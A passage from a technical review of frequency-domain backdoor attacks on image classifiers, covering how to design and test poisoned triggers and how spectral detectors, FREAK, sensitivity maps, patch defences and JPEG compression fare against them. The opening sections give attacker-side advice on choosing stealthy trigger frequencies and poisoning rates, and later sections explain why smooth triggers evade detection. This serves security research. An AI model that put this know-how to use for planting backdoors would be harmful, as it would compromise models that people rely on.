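| Insensitive, low image power | Hard to learn | Easy to learn |
| Insensitive, high image power | Hard to learn | Hard to learn |

The third group may be nearly empty for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, because Yin and colleagues found that such a network is sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Their networks trained with Gaussian noise were robust at high frequencies, where images have little power. Mapping a network trained with Gaussian noise, and then training the poisoned network with the same noise, would fill the group.

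Every trigger should contain the same number of waves, for example 50, with equal energy in each and the same total norm. The attacker should add the waves to the image instead of replacing the image's coefficients, so that the norm measures only the trigger. Phases should be random, to avoid the bright spot that equal phases produce. The sensitivity map should use waves about as faint as those in the trigger.

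The experiment should also compare four ways of choosing the 50 waves: from a map of the victim's architecture, from a map of a different architecture, from the dataset's power spectrum alone, and at random. The network used to make the first map should have different starting weights from the one the attacker poisons. If the first map works no better than the second, the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture. If it works no better than the power spectrum, the attacker doesn't need a network to choose the waves.

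The poisoning rates tested need to span the point at which each trigger starts to work. On CIFAR-10, rates of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 1% would span it for most of the networks that Hammoud and Ghanem tested. A good summary is the poisoning rate at which the attack success rate (ASR) passes 50%. The same table should include each trigger's ASR on an unpoisoned network.

Repeated runs are essential near the jump, where one run may fail and the next succeed. If ASRs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 6.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 9.5 points. A ten-point advantage for the map would then be indistinguishable from chance. With 20 runs for each trigger, the standard error of the difference falls to 4.7 points. Random sets also need several draws, because some may include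 a very low frequency by chance.

Putting two triggers into the same network would require fewer training runs. Hammoud and Ghanem have trained networks with two triggers, each tied to its own class. A researcher could tie a high-sensitivity wave from the map to one class and a low-sensitivity wave with equal image power to another, then swap the classes in a second run. Both triggers would share the same starting weights and training, which would cancel much of the variation between runs. The triggers might interfere with each other, so the researcher would need to confirm the result with a few runs that use one trigger at a time.

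## How to detect and remove frequency-domain triggers

A defender rarely knows which frequencies an attacker chose for a trigger. A defender who collects images and trains a network on them can inspect the training set, but one who receives a trained network, like the victim in Hammoud and Ghanem's attack, has only the network, some clean images and the images that arrive during use. Checking the images first makes sense because the simplest test can be run without access to the network. The next steps are to inspect the network and to consider processing every image before classification.

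### Classifying images by their spectra

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, trained a separate classifier to detect triggered images from their discrete cosine transform, which gives the strength of each cosine pattern in an image. The defender doesn't need examples of the real trigger. Zeng and colleagues altered copies of clean images by adding a white or coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint second picture, and trained the detector to distinguish the copies from the originals. For CIFAR-10, they used 50,000 of each. They then tested the detector on triggers that were not in its training data.

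| Dataset | Average detection rate | Lowest detection rate | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 90.5% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.1% | 92.6% | 12.1% |
| PubFig (faces) | 99.5% | 96.9% | 1.4% |

The 98.50% detection rate is the average over all 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. The last column can be calculated from the reported accuracies because half of each test set was clean. It leaves out one PubFig trigger, whose accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of 12%. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 pixels instead of spectra caught only 26% of triggered images on average.

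The spectra help detect these triggers because most of them add power at high frequencies, where photographs have little. A small patch has sharp edges, which contain high frequencies, and noise-like triggers contain them too. Networks that generate fake facial features enlarge small arrays to full size, which leaves high-frequency traces.

Zeng and colleagues also argue that blending in an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels differ more. This explanation is doubtful because if two unrelated pictures both follow the 1/f² rule, their sum does too. The hard outlines of the cartoon they blended in probably added high frequencies.

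The detector doesn't transfer well to new kinds of image. When applied to traffic signs, the CIFAR-10 detector caught over 96% of the triggered images but also flagged about 63% of the clean ones. Fine-tuning it on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced false alarms to about 17% for most triggers, but its detection rate for the blended trigger fell from 96.2% to 45.7%.

Zeng and colleagues didn't test triggers as faint as Hammoud and Ghanem's. Those triggers leave a different trace because they set the chosen frequencies to the same values in every image. A defender with several suspicious images could look for frequency coefficients that are almost identical across them. Rounding and clipping would make the values differ slightly, and the test would miss a trigger if the attacker added it to an image's existing coefficients instead of replacing them.

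### Why smooth triggers escape

Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger without high frequencies, by computing a universal perturbation and smoothing it at every step. With a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR of 97.25% on a small convolutional network, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50% to 84.54%. Triggers made by smoothing ordinary patches and pictures averaged an ASR of only 75.54%, and clean accuracy fell to 76.29%.

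A detector that has learned to treat high frequencies as a sign of tampering has no basis for flagging a smooth trigger, because the trigger adds power only at low frequencies.

Retraining the detector for one epoch on 10,000 clean images and 10,000 with the smooth trigger improved it. It then classified 82.49% of images correctly and caught 89.37% of images with other smoothed triggers that weren't in its training data. Rejecting the images it flagged reduced the smooth trigger's ASR to 19.72%. These figures imply that it also rejected about 15% of clean images, if half of the test images were clean. Zeng and colleagues don't report testing it on a second optimised trigger, so it may do worse against an attacker who computes a new one.

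### What false alarms cost

Suppose a detector flags 98% of triggered images and 2% of clean ones. If 0.4% of a 50,000-image training set carries the trigger, the detector would flag 196 of the 200 triggered images and 996 of the 49,800 clean ones, so only about 16% of the flagged images would carry the trigger.

| | Images | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 200 | 196 | 4 |
| Clean | 49,800 | 996 | – |

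The detector flags about five clean images for each poisoned one. With the 12% false-alarm rate on traffic signs, it would flag about 30.

Deleting everything the detector flags is still practical because it removes only 2.4% of the training set. The four missed images are probably too few to plant Hammoud and Ghanem's backdoor in a ResNet18, since even 50 had almost no effect. The checkerboard trigger is more dangerous because a single poisoned image gave it an ASR of 74%. If the attacker plants 20 such images and the detector catches each with 98% probability, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

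False alarms are a bigger problem once the network is in use. If one incoming image in a million carries the trigger, the same detector raises about 20,000 false alarms for each true one. A system that rejects every flagged image would turn away 2% of its legitimate users, and a person reviewing the alarms would almost never find an attack.

### Checking which frequencies the network uses on each image

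*Don't FREAK Out* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) presents FREAK, a detector that tests how the suspect network responds to each image. It is based on the idea that a backdoored network relies on different frequencies when the trigger is present. The defender needs 160 clean images and access to the network's gradients.

1. Compute how quickly the score of the predicted class changes as each wave in the image becomes stronger.
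2. Mark the 5,000 frequencies with the largest gradients, and count the marks in each region of the frequency grid.
3. Average the marks over 32 clean images. For each of the other 128, measure the Wasserstein distance from this average, which is the least movement needed to turn one arrangement of marks into the other.
4. Fit a normal distribution to these distances, and compute the log-likelihood of each one, which is low when the distance is unusual. Record the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihoods.
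5. Compute the same quantity for each new image, and flag the image if it is more than α standard deviations from the mean. They used α = 1.

FREAK was tested on ImageNet with a ResNet18, using 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. The last two rows of the table come from Yang and colleagues, who ran FREAK against their checkerboard trigger.

| Trigger | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
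|---|---|---|
| Hammoud and Ghanem's map-based trigger | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| FTrojan | 100.00% | 1.39% |
| FIBA (low frequencies of a second picture) | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| BadNets (square in the corner) | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| SIG (one sinusoid) | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blend (faint second picture) | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 2.34% | 1.95% |
| Checkerboard, ImageNet subset | 30.08% | 6.79% |
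| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | 49.05% | 13.86% |

FREAK is very effective against the two faint frequency triggers at the top. It does somewhat worse against FIBA. Hammoud and colleagues attribute this to FIBA's use of low frequencies that a clean network also relies on. Against warping, FREAK flags triggered images hardly more often than clean ones.

FREAK may miss many checkerboards because few of the training images were poisoned. Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of the ImageNet subset and kept the correct labels, while Hammoud and colleagues give their poisoning rate as 5% in one place and 10% in another. A network that learns the trigger from fewer images may change its use of frequencies less. Yang and colleagues suggest that FREAK misses the checkerboards because the pattern is faint, but this is unlikely, since their checkerboard on the ImageNet subset had roughly 19 times the norm of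 the map-based trigger that FREAK almost always caught. Testing FREAK on a map-based trigger at a poisoning rate of 1% or below would show whether the rate is the reason.

A defender should also measure the false-alarm rate before relying on the threshold. If the distances of clean images followed the fitted normal distribution, α = 1 would flag about 12% of them. The rates on ImageNet were much lower, so the distances there evidently didn't follow it, and the rate could differ on another network.

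### Inspecting the network's sensitivity map

A defender who has the network can map its sensitivity to different frequencies and look for signs of poisoning. Hammoud and Ghanem compared the maps of poisoned and clean ResNet18 networks. On ImageNet, the BadNets square and the Blend picture changed the map considerably, as did triggers at random or insensitive frequencies, but triggers at the most sensitive frequencies changed it only mildly. On CIFAR-10, where the comparison also included Blend and a clean-label attack, the trigger at the most sensitive frequencies again produced the map most similar to the clean network's.

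One likely reason is that an already high error rate cannot rise much. Suppose a strong wave makes a clean CIFAR-10 network misclassify 85% of images at one frequency and 15% at another. If poisoning makes the network assign every image with either wave to the target class, both error rates become 90%. The error rate then rises by 5 points at the sensitive frequency and 75 points at the insensitive one.

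Recording which class the network predicts could therefore reveal more than recording only whether the prediction is wrong. If many waves push images into the same class, that class may be the attacker's target. Clean networks also favour a few classes under universal perturbations, so a defender would need to know how strong this tendency normally is.

Hammoud and Ghanem showed the differences between maps in pictures, but they report no numerical distance and no tested threshold for calling a network poisoned. The comparison also needs a clean reference network with the same architecture and training, which someone who outsourced the training probably doesn't have. A fair test would map several clean networks trained from different starting weights and flag a suspect network only if its map differs from the clean maps by more than those maps differ from one another.

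Meta Neural Analysis trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored networks, so no one has to choose a detection threshold by hand. Zeng and colleagues tested it on networks with their smooth trigger and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a backdoored network as more suspicious than a clean one. The AUC was 0.0776, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which means the method usually ranked the backdoored networks as less suspicious. Including smooth triggers in its training raised the AUC to 0.694, but its detection accuracy was only 42.85%.

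### Why defences built for patches do poorly

Many backdoor defences assume that the trigger covers a small area or produces a distinct group of internal signals. Hammoud and Ghanem tested six defences against their trigger.

| Defence | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A class that an unusually small pattern can trigger | Anomaly index below the alarm level of 2 |
| Grad-CAM | A shift of the network's focus to the trigger | Focus hardly changed |
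| Pruning | Neurons that are inactive on clean images | Backdoor survived even when clean accuracy fell sharply |
| STRIP | Predictions that stay the same when the image is blended with others | No clear difference |
| Activation Clustering | Two groups among a class's internal features | Similar scores for all ten classes |
| Spectral Signatures | Outliers among a class's internal features | Caught 6%, 45% and 33% of poisoned images on three networks |

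Neural Cleanse and Grad-CAM fail because the trigger covers the whole image. Neural Cleanse favours patterns that change few pixels, but this trigger is a wave that slightly changes almost all of them. Grad-CAM can't single out a suspicious region. Hammoud and Ghanem suggest that pruning fails because the network stores a faint trigger across most of its weights, but they don't test this directly.

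STRIP relies on the trigger still working after the defender blends the image with a clean one. A bold patch may still work after an equal blend halves its strength, but a faint wave may not. The STRIP test used VGG19, and its results at a poisoning rate of 0.4% are uninformative because the attack success rate was below 3% on both datasets, so there was no working backdoor to detect.

On DenseNet121, Spectral Signatures flagged 6% of poisoned images and 7.3% of clean ones, which is no better than chance. On ResNet34, it caught 45% of poisoned images. At that rate, a CIFAR-10 training set with 200 poisoned images would still have 110 after filtering. ResNet34 had an attack success rate of 66% with only 100.

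### Removing the trigger with compression

A defender can also remove a trigger without identifying it, by processing every image before classification. JPEG compression, for example, divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and applies a cosine transform to each. It then divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, usually with larger steps for higher frequencies.

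Compression erases a weak trigger only at frequencies where the image's coefficients are also small. Suppose the quantization step is 40 at a high frequency where the image's coefficients lie between −5 and 5. A trigger that adds 10 shifts them to between 5 and 15, which all round to zero, so the trigger disappears. At a low frequency, the step might be 10 and the image's coefficients might range over hundreds. A trigger that adds 3 then changes the rounded value in about three blocks out of ten, by 10 each time, so it still adds 3 on average.

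An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it, can have a similar effect. Its training rewards reproducing the content that makes up most of an image, so it tends to lose faint patterns at frequencies that photographs rarely use.

Compression and the autoencoder both reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger from 99.44% to almost zero on CIFAR-10. But clean accuracy fell from 94.38% to 86.91% with compression and to 83.15% with the autoencoder. FIBA, which uses low frequencies, kept an ASR of 92.85% after compression and 71.43% after the autoencoder. Those two rates match 13/14 and 10/14, so the test may have used as few as 14 triggered images. With 14 images, an observed ASR of zero is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 19%.

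FIBA's trigger is also much stronger than theirs, so it could have survived because of its strength rather than its frequency. Yang and colleagues provide a closer comparison on CIFAR-10. They tested a one-pixel checkerboard and a lower-frequency one made of 2×2 blocks, both with a change of 10 steps per pixel. The accuracies are for the network with the one-pixel trigger.

| Processing | Clean accuracy | ASR, one-pixel checkerboard | ASR, 2×2 blocks |
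|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 93.86% | 44.77% | 52.81% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 91.49% | 0.80% | 23.87% |
| Gaussian blur, width 1 | 93.08% | 0.67% | 70.84% |
| Deleting the 64 highest cosine frequencies | 94.90% | 0.55% | 47.91% |

The lower-frequency pattern survived every treatment better, although this may be partly because it had 100 poisoned images instead of 20. Deleting the highest frequencies preserved clean accuracy best, with no loss from the 94.55% measured without any defence.

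Removing only the checkerboard worked less well. Yang and colleagues measured how much checkerboard each image contained and subtracted it, but the one-pixel trigger still had an attack success rate of 50.04%. In principle, a triggered image and its clean original should be identical after this subtraction. The attack probably still works because clipping prevented the attacker from adding the full pattern to very dark or bright pixels, and the subtraction leaves part of it behind there.

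An attacker who expects a particular defence can often train the network to withstand it, so all these results are best cases for the defender.

### Why BadViM might survive compression

Wu and Zhang report that BadViM kept an ASR of 98.54% under JPEG compression, compared with 99.98% without it. They attribute this to the trigger's use of the frequencies to which Vision Mamba is most sensitive, which are often low or middle frequencies that JPEG preserves. The checkerboard results and the rounding example both support the idea that lower frequencies survive better.

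It may or may not apply to BadViM, which has no published sensitivity map or trigger spectrum to check it against. Hammoud and Ghanem also placed their trigger at sensitive frequencies, and it disappeared, so this placement alone doesn't protect a trigger. Wu and Zhang also don't report the JPEG quality, and mild compression might have little effect on any strong trigger. Under the same compression, the earlier attack they used for comparison lost only 1.9 points, from 97.89% to 95.98%, and BadViM lost 1.4.

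Another test in the BadViM paper casts doubt on whether the trigger relies on very low frequencies. BadViM still had an attack success rate of 99.85% after the image's patches were shuffled. If the patches were 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, a wave with fewer than 14 cycles across the image in each direction wouldn't complete a cycle within any patch, and shuffling would break it up. The network may therefore have learned a higher-frequency texture that fits inside a patch, or a general increase in variation. Publishing the trigger's spectrum and repeating the test at several JPEG qualities would help settle this.

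### How defences from 2025 perform

Yang and colleagues tested 19 published defences against the checkerboard, including six from 2025. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network had a clean accuracy of 94.55% and an attack success rate of 95.72%.

| Defence | Method | Clean data needed | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESTI | Separates training images by their loss | 1% | ASR 97.23% | None; accuracy 94.61% |
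| D3 | Moves the weights away from their backdoored values | Not given | ASR 95.61% | 0.7 points; accuracy 93.85% |
| PoisonSpot | Tracks each training image's effect on the weights | 5% | Caught 5% of poisoned images | Flagged 73.84% of clean images |
| FLARE | Clusters internal features from many layers | Not given | Caught none | Accuracy not reported |
| BARBIE | Looks for a class that dominates the internal features | Not given | Caught 2% of poisoned networks | Flagged 7.3% of clean networks |
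| DeBackdoor | Searches for a working trigger using queries | Not given | Best trigger worked on 7% of images; alarm level 90% | Doesn't alter the network |

None of the six defences stopped the attack. Several look for poisoned images that form a separate group, which is hard to detect when only 20 of the 5,000 images in a class are poisoned and all 20 are correctly labelled. Older defences generally did no better, and some needed more data. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the network on 5% clean data, left the attack success rate at 94.81%.

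Yang and colleagues also designed the attack, so an independent test of these defences would be valuable. Their results don't show how the 2025 methods would perform against a map-based trigger with several hundred mislabelled images, since those images could form a more visible group. Against the one-pixel checkerboard, all six defences did worse than deleting the 64 highest cosine frequencies, which requires no clean data.
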